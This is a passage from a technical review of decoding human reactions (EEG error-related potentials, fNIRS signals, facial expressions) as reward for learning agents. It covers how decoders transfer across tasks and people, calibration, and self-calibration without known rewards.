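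The table compares decoders trained on a different game with decoders trained on the game itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC after transfer | AUC when trained on the tested game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | Maze | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Wobble | Maze | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Maze | Catch | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Maze | Wobble | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Decoders trained on Catch or Maze transfer to the other game with little loss. Transfer to and from Wobble is worse, and Wobble was also the hardest game to decode when training and testing used the same game. The AUC of 0.81 in the first row means that the decoder ranks moves well above chance. Xu and colleagues describe it as evidence that errors in Catch capture more than 80% of the variability of errors in Maze, but AUC doesn't measure that. Like Kendall's tau, AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it also doesn't test whether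 a threshold chosen on Catch still separates right from wrong moves in Maze.

The researchers also used decoded ErrPs to train an agent on Maze, where the game's own reward came only at the end. In the simplest version, the agent lost reward for each move the decoder flagged as an error. Someone had to watch every move during training, which averaged about 2,070 moves per person, or 52 minutes at 1.5 seconds per move.

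In the version that used fewer labels, people watched 20 trajectories before training began. From labels decoded from their brain signals, the agent learned which moves a person would approve of and received a bonus for those moves, whose weight fell from 3 to about 1.1 after 80 episodes. To reduce the effect of misread signals, Xu and colleagues treated each label as evidence about a person who usually, but not always, approves of the best moves. This version used about 506 labels on average, or 13 minutes of watching. They report that feedback made learning 2.25 times as fast.

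It isn't clear how much of that gain depends on transfer. The paper presents a decoder trained on simple, known games as the practical way to label moves in a new one, but its account of the Maze training doesn't specify which game the decoder was trained on. If it was Maze, the right moves were already known, and 2.25 is an optimistic estimate of what a transferred decoder would achieve.

### When the same error arrives later

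*Task-Dependent Signal Variations in EEG Error-Related Potentials for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, 2013) reports a less favorable result. Ten people watched two equally simple tasks. In the first, a circle jumped to one of three rectangles, one of which was the goal. In the second, a square moved one step at a time along a line of 20 positions towards its goal. In both tasks, one move in five was wrong, and participants had to judge every move.

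The brain responses had a different shape in each task. The deepest negative voltage came about 500 milliseconds after an error in the jumping task and 450 in the stepping task. All three main peaks differed significantly in timing but mostly not in height. When only the position of the goal changed, the average response stayed nearly the same.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct moves recognized | Errors recognized |
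|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | Jumping | 89% | 78% |
| Stepping | Jumping | 83% | 66% |
| Stepping | Stepping | 84% | 73% |
| Jumping | Stepping | 90% | 51% |

The decoder in the last row misses almost half of the errors but recognizes *more* of the correct moves than the decoder trained on the stepping task, because it labels moves as correct too often. The average of the two columns falls from 78% to 71%, so part of the 22-point drop in errors recognized comes from a misplaced threshold and the rest from a real loss of information. A misplaced threshold doesn't affect AUC, so the contrast with Xu and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. The losses also varied greatly between people, and some decoders transferred with almost no loss.

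A short delay can do this much damage because an ErrP decoder typically weights the voltage at each moment separately. Suppose the response is a wave with a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative one at 500, so a full cycle lasts 400 milliseconds. If the decoder's weights follow this wave and the response arrives 60 milliseconds late, the match falls to $\cos(360° \times 60/400)$, or 59% of its maximum. With a delay of 100 milliseconds it falls to zero, even though the brain's response is just as strong.

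This suggests shifting the old recordings to fit the new task. Iturrate, Chavarriaga and Montesano (2014), in *Latency Correction of Event-Related Potentials Between Different Experimental Protocols*, attributed most of the variation between tasks to such delays. The correction subtracts the average response to correct moves from the average response to errors in each task, which gives two curves, $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$. It then finds the shift $d$ that makes them match best:

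$$d = \arg\max_{\tau} \sum_t D_{\text{old}}(t)\, D_{\text{new}}(t+\tau)$$

In *Latency correction of error-related potentials reduces BCI calibration time*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues tested the correction live with 12 people, who watched a moving cursor, then a simulated robot arm, then a real one. The responses shifted by about 60 milliseconds between the first two tasks and 41 between the last two. For six people, the researchers trained each new decoder on time-shifted recordings from the previous task plus a few trials from the new one. For the other six, they calibrated each decoder from scratch. On the simulated arm, the first group's decoders reached 75% accuracy in about half as many trials as the second group's. Accuracy after calibration did not differ significantly, though with six people per group the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

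Other researchers have tried to make the decoder less sensitive to timing. Omedes, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Using frequency-domain features for the generalization of EEG error-related potentials*, use the strength of slow oscillations instead of the voltage at each moment, and report a stable pattern across tasks. The strength of an oscillation stays the same when the whole wave arrives later, but strength alone doesn't distinguish a wave that rises first from one that falls first.

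*Choice of training data for classifier transfer in error related potentials* (2015) shortens the time window used by a decoder that is moved between two types of ErrP, one of which occurs when people observe a machine's error. A window from 0.16 to 0.8 seconds after the event worked better than one ending at 0.6 seconds when there was no transfer. The shorter window worked better with transfer because it covered only the part where the two responses have a similar shape. Tuning the window on the training task alone would therefore lead a designer to choose the longer window, which is worse for transfer.

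### Calibration needs the missing labels

Iturrate and colleagues' 2013 experiment also compared adapting an old decoder to a new task with training a new one from scratch. The adapted decoder kept updating its average EEG response to errors and correct moves as examples from the new task arrived. It performed better at first, but the decoder trained only on the new task overtook it after 66 examples in one direction of transfer and 32 in the other. With 100 examples, or about five minutes of EEG, the new decoder was right 77% to 79% of the time.

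For a reaction decoder, though, each of those examples needs a label, so somebody has to know which moves were errors. The latency correction needs the same labels, because it compares the average response to errors with the average response to correct moves. On a real deployment task, nobody has recorded which moves were errors.

A partial solution is to stage a few events that are obviously good or bad. Before learning where its owner likes things, a robot could drop a plastic cup and pick it up several times, using the owner's reactions to measure the delay and set the threshold. This would work only if people react to staged mistakes as they do to real ones, which becomes doubtful once they notice the repetition.

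### Newer tests

Kim and colleagues trained the decoder described in the previous section on eleven people and applied it to a twelfth from the same set of recordings. They therefore moved it to a new person but not to a new task, even though they used recordings of people watching one robot to train another robot.

*Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025) provides the clearest recent comparison of tasks, though it uses a different brain signal. People watch a rapid stream of pictures, and a decoder looks for the response to a target, which is a plane, a car or a person, depending on the task. The average responses to planes and cars differed significantly at 22% of time points. The response to people differed from the response to cars at 36% of time points and from the response to planes at 45%. Decoders trained on planes or cars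 also did worse on people than on the other vehicle.

That pattern fits the idea that transfer fails in proportion to how much the signal changes. But decoders trained on the people task did better on the plane and car tasks than decoders trained on those tasks did on the people task. Similarity between tasks can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The researchers suggest that a more varied training group helped, since the people task had 31 participants and the other two had 20 each.

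A new task can also change how people find out about an error. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), people watched moves in a maze and received feedback by sight, sound and touch, separately or together. ErrPs were harder to decode when the senses received conflicting feedback. The researchers report that a network with several branches and additional training targets gave more stable results. A household robot would create such a conflict if it dropped a plate while playing a cheerful sound, and a decoder trained on silent videos would have no examples of it.

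### Why transfer fails

Some causes of failure have been measured by comparing decoders or signals under different conditions. Others rest on argument, sometimes with indirect evidence.

| What changes in the new task | Brain signals | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Measured | Argued |
| Stakes | Argued | Argued |
| Expectations | Measured once, with no loss found | Argued |
| Delayed consequences | Argued | Argued |
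| What people are reacting to | Measured for eye movements | Argued |
| Meaning of a reaction | Argued | Argued |

**Timing.** For faces, the main evidence is that Cui and colleagues avoided using their window for the sorting task because they expected it to be too short. They didn't report how badly it would have done. A designer can check for the problem by lining up the decoder's output with the events in the new task. If the output changes consistently but too early or too late, the reactions are there and the window is in the wrong place. If it doesn't change at all, adjusting the window probably won't help. Averaging over the whole trajectory avoids having to choose a window, but it doesn't show which part of the trajectory people liked.

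The stakes were lower in the sorting task, where a can was worth $2 and the worst mistake cost $1, than in Robotaxi, where a passenger was worth $6 and the worst mistake cost $5. If smaller sums produce weaker expressions, the sorting scores should cluster around the value for a blank face. They do lie close together, but averaging would have had that effect anyway. Researchers could separate the effect of stakes from that of averaging by showing the same trajectories to groups with different payments, but nobody seems to have done this for a reaction decoder. Ranking trajectories within the new task partly solves the problem, because weaker reactions can still be in the right order.

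Xu and colleagues' analysis of Maze recordings from 12 people provides some indirect evidence. The decoder recognized 77% of errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square and 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. Nine of the ten situations with the highest accuracy involved a wrong move. The researchers suggest that some errors matter more to people and so produce a stronger response. A wrong move is also easier to see than a failure to move, which would explain the difference even if both kinds of error mattered equally. Under either explanation, a decoder will miss more errors on a task where the typical mistake is doing nothing.

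People's expectations of an agent depend on how well it has been doing, and the agent in a new task usually has a different record. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, researchers usually calibrate ErrP decoders with an error rate of 20% to 30%. An agent that starts by moving at random will make many more errors than that, and a trained agent will make far fewer.

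In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, people watched three devices that began with random movements and learned from decoded ErrPs. Average decoding accuracy was between 72.5% and 74.3% on the three tasks, and it did not change significantly as the devices improved and errors became rarer. This is direct evidence against the worry that ErrP decoders stop working once the agent gets better, although each device learned a fairly simple task.

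The timing of the response may still drift. *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* found that an early part of the ErrP came sooner as sessions went on, most plausibly because people became used to the task. A latency correction measured in the first five minutes could be out of date by the end of the hour. There is no comparable test for faces, but drift remains a theoretical concern because prediction error shrinks as an agent improves.

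**Delayed consequences.** In both of Cui and colleagues' tasks, an action has little effect on what the agent can earn later, but in many useful tasks the effect is larger. Suppose a robot loading a dishwasher puts a large pan in first, which leaves too little room for the plates. An observer who sees the problem coming will frown when the robot loads the pan. Another will look content until the last plate doesn't fit, and the decoder will then assign the low reward to loading that plate instead of the pan.

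In the data, this would appear as a run of good scores followed by a bad outcome, with observers disagreeing most about the early steps. An agent that treats the scores as rewards could still learn to avoid the pan, because reinforcement learning carries a late penalty back to earlier actions. But the agent can't distinguish the first observer's frown, which anticipates later consequences, from the second observer's, which doesn't, so it may count the same mistake twice. Cui and colleagues suggest designing training tasks with long-term effects and using faces to predict the eventual return, but no results exist yet.

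A decoder can do well on its training task by using signals unrelated to the observer's judgment. In the jumping task, the circle could move up, left or right. When the goal was on the right, every jump to the left was an error, so an observer's eyes moved left only after errors. Eye movements create voltages that the electrodes pick up, so a decoder could recognize errors from these voltages without using any response from the brain's error system. When the goal is on the left, the same eye movement follows a correct jump, and a decoder that relied on it would mistake the jump for an error.

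Iturrate and colleagues trained a decoder on one goal position and tested it on another. With the raw EEG, accuracy fell by 14 to 17 percentage points. They then separated the EEG into independent components and kept only those that seemed to come from two brain areas involved in processing errors. Accuracy on the original goal position dropped from 92% to 89% for correct moves and from 83% to 78% for errors, but moving the goal then lowered it by only about 6 points. A very high score on the training task followed by a large drop after a trivial change is therefore a warning sign. Filtering did not remove the differences between the jumping and stepping tasks, so those differences can't all come from eye movements.

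Decoders that read faces could have a similar problem. More than half of the numbers in EMPATHIC's input describe head movement, and people may turn or lower their heads to follow a robot arm. The sorting scores could partly reflect where the arm went, because a trajectory that ends at the bin draws the head in a different direction from one that doesn't. Running the decoder on people who follow the arm but have no stake in the result would test this. Cui and colleagues also note that their observers had nothing to do except watch. Outside the laboratory, people with their own work also react to that work, so a decoder would have to infer which reactions concern the robot.

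A smile's meaning may change between tasks. People might smile at a toy robot that falls over but not at a hospital robot that does the same. In Robotaxi, smiles accompanied good and bad events about equally, but because this result comes from a single task, it shows that smiles are ambiguous, not that their meaning changes between tasks.

The sign of tau would distinguish a change in what reactions mean from most other failures. Late, weak or irrelevant reactions make a decoder's ranking more random and move tau towards 0. If people smile at failures in the new task after smiling at successes in the old one, tau becomes negative, and more data increases the decoder's confidence in the wrong ranking. An observer who wants the robot to fail would produce the same pattern, so when tau is negative, the experimenter also needs to ask what the person was hoping for.

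EMPATHIC learns what expressions mean from data, but once training ends, that meaning is as fixed as in a hand-written rule that always scores a smile as +1. Cui and colleagues trained the network on only one task, so it could not distinguish reactions specific to the taxi task from the way people react in general. Training on several tasks with different kinds of failure would at least help the network learn which expressions are reliable.

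## Fitting the decoder to a particular person

Even on its own training task, EMPATHIC's decoder ranked the rewards well for some observers and badly for others. Part of that spread is chance, because Cui and colleagues tested only one held-out episode per person. Random guessing would give a tau of 1 for about three of the 17 observers and −1 for another three, so a single episode is weak evidence of how readable a person is.

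Better evidence comes from the episodes that the six human judges watched. The decoder mostly failed on the same observers as the judges did, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the judges and the decoder were given the same episode of each observer, so the episode may have been hard to read rather than the person, for example because the taxi hit few objects or hit several in quick succession. Each observer's other two episodes could show whether that person is always hard to read.

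Cui and colleagues conjectured that decoders fitted to one person would work better, but they didn't test this. The training data for their shared decoder included episodes from everyone in the held-out test. Retraining the decoder without a person's episodes, then testing it on that person, would show how much those episodes had helped.

### Strength, choice of reaction and timing

Observers differ in how strongly they react, which reactions they show and how long they take to react. Correcting for one of these differences does not correct for the other two.

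Strength is the easiest to correct. Suppose software measures how far people lower their eyebrows. Observer A's reading averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and reaches 0.5 in a frown. Observer B's averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and reaches 2.5. A decoder that used the raw numbers would take B's resting face for a frown twice as deep as A's. The usual remedy is to normalize each reading $x$ by the person's own average $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$:

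$$z = \frac{x - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Both frowns now have a value of 3. This normalization needs a short recording of the person but no labels. It works badly for someone who barely moves, because dividing by a tiny $\sigma_p$ magnifies the software's measurement errors until they look like expressions. The baseline also has to come from a neutral period. If the agent is failing while the software records the baseline, the average includes the frowns, and subtracting it removes them.

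EMPATHIC subtracts a running average from the head measurements. It doesn't describe a similar step for the facial measurements, although one of the papers it cites for OpenFace is about normalizing them for each person.

Normalization can't help when the same reaction means different things in different people. If A smiles at pickups and B smiles at crashes, normalization still gives both smiles the same value. A shared decoder would learn to ignore smiles, while a personal decoder could learn what each person's smile means. The Robotaxi recordings may contain this pattern. Smiles accompanied good and bad events about equally, but that count pools all 17 observers and could be the same even if each of them smiled at only one kind of event. A researcher can check and correct for this only with labels showing which events were good and which were bad.

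If a person reacts late, the decoder needs a later or longer reaction window. In *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, researchers chose a separate EEG window for each participant by comparing the average responses to 22 errors and 50 correct trials. The windows came 0.45 seconds after the error on average and lasted 0.385 seconds. Choosing a window also takes labels, but not many, because only two numbers have to be estimated. The researchers used the same trials to choose the window and train the decoder, which can make a decoder look better than it is, but they then tested it in a separate live phase.

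### Blood oxygen from 25 people

The fNIRS experiment by Santaniello and colleagues is the most direct test of these options with reactions to an agent. It had 25 participants aged 19 to 27 (14 women and 11 men). The researchers excluded two from the analysis because of technical problems or because they didn't agree to the release of their data.

The agents worked in three simulated domains. A robot arm had to carry a cube to a marked spot, a spacecraft had to land between two flags (Lunar Lander), and a bird had to fly through gaps between pipes (Flappy Bird). Participants either watched the agent or steered it themselves, for a total of six conditions. Each person did three or four conditions, each lasting two to five minutes.

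The researchers labeled the agent's behavior optimal, suboptimal or worst-case. In Lunar Lander, optimal agents usually landed between the flags, suboptimal ones landed elsewhere and worst-case ones crashed. In Flappy Bird, optimal agents typically cleared more than 15 pipes, suboptimal ones 5 to 15, and worst-case ones at most 5. The suboptimal robot arm moved smoothly to the wrong place, and the worst-case arm jerked about and dropped or threw the cube. In the two-label version, the researchers distinguished only optimal from suboptimal behavior.

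Models trained and tested on a single person reached an F1 score of 0.79 with two labels and 0.75 with three. None of these models could predict the agent's performance from anyone else's brain signals. Santaniello and colleagues also trained networks on groups of people. They tested these networks on other data from the same people, on people left out of the training, and on the left-out people again after *fine-tuning* (further training) with 20% of that person's data. The averages in the table are simple means of the six conditions.

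| Condition | Two labels: known people | New person | After tuning | Three labels: known people | New person | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot arm, steering | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lunar Lander, steering | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
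| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Flappy Bird, steering | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On new people, the networks did no better than guessing. Santaniello and colleagues see some potential in the condition where people watched the robot arm, but its score of 0.54 is only slightly above 0.50. The researchers used a 20-second rest at the start of every recording as the person's baseline, but correcting for it was not enough to make the networks work on new people.

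The paper states that fine-tuning raised the scores by 17% with two labels and 41% with three. The table supports the second figure, but the two-label average rises from 0.49 to 0.55, which is nearer 13%. Percentage increases also make gains look larger when scores start at chance. The tuned two-label scores lie between 0.52 and 0.57, so an agent that relied on them would receive feedback only slightly better than chance. The three-label result is more encouraging, with an average of 0.41 against 0.33, though two of its six scores have standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.12.

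Even these gains may not mean that the network learned to interpret the new person's reactions. Several of the scores before tuning are below chance, which can happen when a model gives nearly every window the same label. If half of the windows are suboptimal and a model labels all of them suboptimal, its F1 score averaged over the two labels is 0.33. Fine-tuning could raise such a score just by moving the threshold between the labels, without making the model better at telling the two kinds of window apart. Reporting the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would have separated the two effects.

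There was also very little tuning data. Two to five minutes of recording, with a new window every one to two seconds, gives 60 to 300 windows. Tuning used 20% of those, or 12 to 60, before the researchers discarded some to balance the labels. More data might help. The models that predicted a continuous measure of the agent's error instead of a label got 30% of the new person's data, and this helped noticeably in only one condition, Lunar Lander with steering, where the share of variation they explained rose from 1% to 23%. Comparable models explained about 80% for people in the training set.

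### Overlapping windows in training and test data

An obvious explanation for the drop from 0.79 for a single person to chance for a new one is that brains differ, but the single-person figure may also be too high. Santaniello and colleagues used 60% of their windows for training, 20% for testing and 20% for validation, and the paper doesn't mention keeping overlapping windows in the same set.

If the windows were split at random, most test windows had a near-copy in the training set, because neighboring windows overlap so much. The chance that at least one of a window's two neighbors is in the training set is $1 - 0.4^2$, or 84%, though discarding windows to balance the labels lowers this somewhat. Neighbors also nearly always have the same label. A model could therefore score well by matching a test window to its neighbor and repeating that neighbor's label, even if blood oxygen had nothing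 to do with the agent's performance.

Slow drift would have a similar effect even if the windows didn't overlap. The researchers' filter kept fluctuations with cycles as long as 1,000 seconds, more than three times the length of the longest condition. If a person's blood oxygen rose steadily for four minutes, its level would indicate roughly how much time had passed. A model trained on most of the other windows from the same minute could then predict how the agent was doing at that point.

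Two results fit this explanation, though neither proves it. First, the single-person score fell only from 0.79 to 0.75 when the number of labels rose from two to three, a change that makes guessing harder but leaves copying a neighbor's label just as easy. Second, in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, a shorter report on the same project, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) found that the average level of the signal within a window was one of two measurements crucial to good performance. Drift most directly changes this average, although a real response to the agent would change it too.

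Fine-tuned scores could be too high for the same reason, but less so, because with 20% of the windows in the tuning set, only about 36% of test windows would have an immediate neighbor there. This problem does not affect the scores for new people, because the networks were trained without data from them. The recordings are public, so anyone could repeat the single-person test with entire episodes held out. Until somebody does, the 0.79 is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate of how well a personal fNIRS decoder would do on the next episode.

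### Error-related potentials in unfamiliar people

ErrPs carry over to new people much better. In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) compared five decoders, testing each only on people it had not learned from. They made the test fairly realistic by using three electrodes and a filter that needs no future data. They also scaled each new person's signal with the training group's averages, so the decoders had no personal baseline.

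On one public set of EEG recordings from 11 people, the five decoders had average AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86. On another, from 6 people, they were between 0.73 and 0.79. The standard deviation between people was about 0.1 in both sets, while the average AUCs of the best and worst decoders in the larger set differed by 0.03. AUC therefore depends more on the person than on which of the five decoders is used. EEGNet, a network with about 2,000 adjustable weights, had the highest average in both sets, and a network with 560,000 did slightly worse.

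Wyman and Hirshfield also examined their decoder's mistakes. In the larger set, the errors it missed had produced weaker brain responses than the errors it found. The responses that caused false alarms had nearly the same shape as real error responses but were smaller. Some may have been genuine responses to a correct action that the person hadn't expected, and fitting the decoder to that person would not remove those false alarms.

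Kim and colleagues report a similar spread with 12 people. Most of their decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time on the person left out, but some were barely better than chance.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for fNIRS, because they use different measures and each error in the EEG recordings had a clear starting moment. Still, an AUC of 0.8 for a person the decoder was not trained on is far above chance, and no fNIRS result is nearly as far above it.

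### Generic and personal ErrP decoders

Researchers train a *generic* decoder on other people and apply it unchanged to a new person. This spares the new person calibration, which usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, where people steered a robot, calibration took up 8 of the session's 12 blocks.

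Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024), in *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using a generic decoder instead of one fitted to the person. Seven people pressed keys to turn a snake left or right in a game, and one turn in five went the wrong way. Each person played once with dry electrodes and once with wet ones, which record a cleaner signal. The paper also reviews earlier experiments, including one by Schönleitner and colleagues with 12 people and one by Iturrate and colleagues in which each decoder learned from only three people. All figures except those in the last row are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on errors and the accuracy on correct actions.

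| Recordings | Generic decoder | Tuned with the person's labels | Personal decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schönleitner and colleagues | 72.7% | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| Snake game, dry electrodes | 71.2% | – | 78.8% |
| Snake game, wet electrodes | 72.6% | – | 82.3% |
| Iturrate and colleagues (plain accuracy) | 70% | – | 76% |

The personal decoder scores higher than the generic one in every comparison, by 6 to 16 points. Tuning the generic decoder with labeled examples recovered about three quarters of the difference in the one experiment that tried it. Tuning without labels lowered the generic decoder's average to 68.5%.

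Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also trained a decoder without real data. They simulated the EEG of 15 people, randomly varying the size, width and timing of each brain response. The decoder detected errors about as well as one trained on other real players, but it misjudged more of the correct moves. Its balanced accuracy was 62.7% with dry electrodes and 71.0% with wet ones. The researchers suggest that they simulated the response to correct moves less faithfully because few papers describe it.

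Another experiment they review suggests a source of training data that takes less effort to collect than a full calibration. Kim and Kirchner trained decoders on errors that a person had watched, then used them on errors the same person encountered while operating a system. Balanced accuracy was 79%, slightly higher than the 75% for decoders trained on other people operating that system.

*Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* is the most realistic test of a generic decoder, because the decoder ran live and scanned the EEG continuously. It had been trained on EEG from 15 able-bodied people. The 16 new participants, eight of whom had spinal cord injuries, controlled a robot arm by moving their hand across a table. In 30% of trials, the arm stopped, rose by 5 centimeters and did not respond to their hand movements until the decoder detected an ErrP.

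The researchers adjusted the decoder's threshold for each participant but didn't retrain the decoder. Everyone started with a threshold of 0.7, so the decoder registered an error only if it gave one a probability above 0.7 twice in a row. After each of the first three blocks, the researchers chose the threshold that would have worked best for that person so far. By the last adjustment, each participant had experienced 27 errors. The final thresholds averaged 0.59 for able-bodied participants and 0.68 for injured ones.

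An error counted as detected only if the decoder gave no false alarm before it and responded within 1.5 seconds. By this strict measure, the decoder detected 56% of errors in able-bodied participants and 47% in injured ones, and it gave no false alarm in 78% and 72% of correct trials. It detected errors better than chance for 11 of the 16 people. When the researchers later trained a personal decoder for each participant, it detected 72% and 55% of errors. That comparison somewhat favors the personal decoders, because each learned from most of the session and the researchers picked its threshold after seeing the results.

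A personal decoder isn't always better, though. In the same team's earlier comparison on the 15 original participants, the generic decoder did about equally well, detecting 73% of errors against 70% for the personal decoders. It was worse for people with above-average results and better for those below average. This may be because a decoder built for an average response works less well on a clear one, while a noisy response gives a personal decoder too little to learn from.

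### What each choice requires

| Choice | Data from the new person | Labels | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decoder for everyone | None | None | Only differences that also occur among the training group |
| Personal baseline | 20 seconds of rest in the fNIRS experiment | None | Strength |
| Personal threshold | 27 errors and 63 correct trials in the live ErrP experiment | Yes | Strength, and a tendency to raise too many or too few alarms |
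| Fine-tuning | Up to a minute in the fNIRS experiment, which was probably too little | Yes | Strength, choice of reaction and timing |
| Decoder per person | Usually 20 to 30 minutes for EEG | Yes | The same, if the person's reactions are clear enough |

The hardest part of fitting a decoder to a particular person is getting labeled reactions. For an EMPATHIC-style decoder, the simplest source is the training task. A new owner could watch a few episodes of Robotaxi before the household robot starts work, and the game's reward would label every reaction. The owner would have to care how the taxi does, and the decoder would still have to transfer to the new task. In the live ErrP experiment, the researchers got labels by making the robot arm fail on purpose. A robot could also ask its owner to press a button after some of its actions. This would give labels for the right task, but the owner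 would have to go back to deliberately teaching the robot for a while.

For ErrPs, a shared decoder with a personal baseline is a reasonable starting point, and a few labeled errors are worth collecting to set the threshold. For fNIRS, a shared decoder isn't worth deploying yet. For faces, nobody has compared the options on a task with rewards. The ERR@HRI models scored poorly on new people, so some fitting will probably be necessary. Fine-tuning is the more practical option, because Robotaxi's three episodes per person are hardly enough to train a network from scratch.

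Any calibration method should allow for the possibility that a person fails it. The live ErrP researchers trained 500 decoders on shuffled labels to measure chance performance for each participant. If a person's real decoder does no better than the shuffled ones, more tuning will mostly fit noise, and the system should ask that person for explicit feedback instead.

### People missing from the training data

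In the live ErrP experiment, seven of the eight able-bodied participants had above-chance results, but only four of the eight with spinal cord injuries did. The other four participants with injuries showed no clear ErrP. A personal decoder would not have helped three of the five participants whose results were at chance.

The injury may not be the cause, since the other four injured participants had much the same responses as the able-bodied group. The researchers note that depression and anxiety affect ErrPs and that people with spinal cord injuries are particularly vulnerable to emotional disorders and distress, but they did not assess participants' mental health or medication. They also found more variation among the able-bodied participants than in their earlier experiments, which they suspect was due to the wider range of ages. People with severe motor impairments are among those who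 could benefit most from a device that corrects its own errors without being told to.

Most of the training data come from a narrow group. The Robotaxi observers and the fNIRS participants were all under 30, and the snake players had an average age of 27. Training a decoder on all but one student and testing it on that student shows whether it works on a new student. A stricter test leaves out a whole group, as the live ErrP experiment did by training only on able-bodied people.

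Excluding participants narrows a sample further. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues dropped one snake player who had slept badly and felt extremely tired. Such exclusions are normal in a laboratory, but a household robot has to work with tired owners too. Wyman and Hirshfield instead kept all 40 participants in a large public collection of EEG recordings, although the original publication had excluded up to six from each experiment.

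A decoder can have good average accuracy and still work badly for some people. If it is right 80% of the time for nine users in ten and 50% of the time for the tenth, its overall accuracy is 77%, only slightly below 80%. But the decoded feedback from the tenth user is worthless, and a robot that treats it as reward will learn from noise. Designers would notice this only if they reported results for each person, or at least for the people with the worst results.

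Cui and colleagues suggest that training on a particular user may protect people whom the original data underrepresent. This could help someone who reacts clearly but unusually, for instance by laughing when annoyed. It would do little for someone whose reactions the sensor can't pick up, such as a person with a partly paralyzed face when the sensor is a camera. A different sensor might help that person more than any amount of calibration, if its signal is clearer. Cui and colleagues also warn against treating a fitted decoder as a description of the person, since it captures only how their reactions relate to reward in one setting.

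## Learning a decoder without a task of known reward

When a deployment task has no labels, a system can learn what the reactions mean and what the observer wants at the same time. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) contrasts this with the usual order, in which a robot first learns to interpret human signals, for example from a predefined reward, and then uses them to learn a task. EMPATHIC follows the usual order.

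Learning the decoder and the goal at the same time seems circular, because the robot needs the decoder to find the goal and needs the goal to label the reactions. Researchers have avoided this problem by making one of two assumptions. In *self-calibration*, the robot has a list of possible goals. In *interaction-grounded learning*, it has no list, but random behavior must fail more often than it succeeds.

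### Self-calibration

In an example adapted from *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014), a robot is in a T-shaped corridor and its owner wants it to go to one end of the crossbar. The robot makes four moves, and after each one a sensor records the owner's reaction as a single number. The robot isn't told whether a high number means approval or disapproval.

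| Move | Reaction | If the goal is the left end | If the goal is the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up the stem | 2 | Correct | Correct |
| Down the stem | 8 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Left along the crossbar | 3 | Correct | Wrong |
| Right along the crossbar | 7 | Wrong | Correct |

If the goal is the left end, the correct moves produced reactions of 2 and 3, and the wrong ones produced 8 and 7. If it is the right end, the correct moves produced 2 and 7, and the wrong ones 8 and 3. The first set of labels separates low reactions from high ones and the second mixes them, so the left end is the better guess. The robot has also learned that low numbers mean approval.

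With real signals, the robot needs a score for how well each goal's labels fit. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, use

$$\text{score}(\xi) = \prod_i \sum_{l} p(e_i \mid l, \theta^{\xi}_{-i})\; p(l \mid s_i, a_i, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a possible goal, $e_i$ is the reaction to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $l$ is either "correct" or "wrong". The signal model $\theta^{\xi}_{-i}$ is fitted to every reaction except $e_i$, using the labels that $\xi$ implies. If $e_i$ were included, a flexible model could memorize the labels of a wrong goal. The last term is the probability of each label if $\xi$ is the goal. Grizou and colleagues set it to 0.9 for the label the goal implies and 0.1 for the other, which allows for a person who misjudges one action in ten.

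### When two goals fit equally well

Now suppose the robot moves only along the crossbar. It goes left, right, left and right, and the reactions are 3, 7, 2 and 8. If the goal is at the left end, the correct moves produced 3 and 2, and the wrong ones 7 and 8. If the goal is at the right end, the labels are reversed but separate the reactions just as well.

If the robot moves only along the crossbar, it can't distinguish an owner who wants the left end and approves with low numbers from one who wants the right end and approves with high numbers, however many moves it makes. If it moves only up and down the stem, both goals imply the same labels, so it learns what the reactions mean but not which end the owner wants.

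The robot therefore has to choose informative moves. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues have it choose actions for which the expected signal differs between the possible goals. They tested this with recorded EEG in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014), where BCI stands for brain-computer interface. A simulated agent that always headed for the most probable goal never identified a goal within 400 actions.

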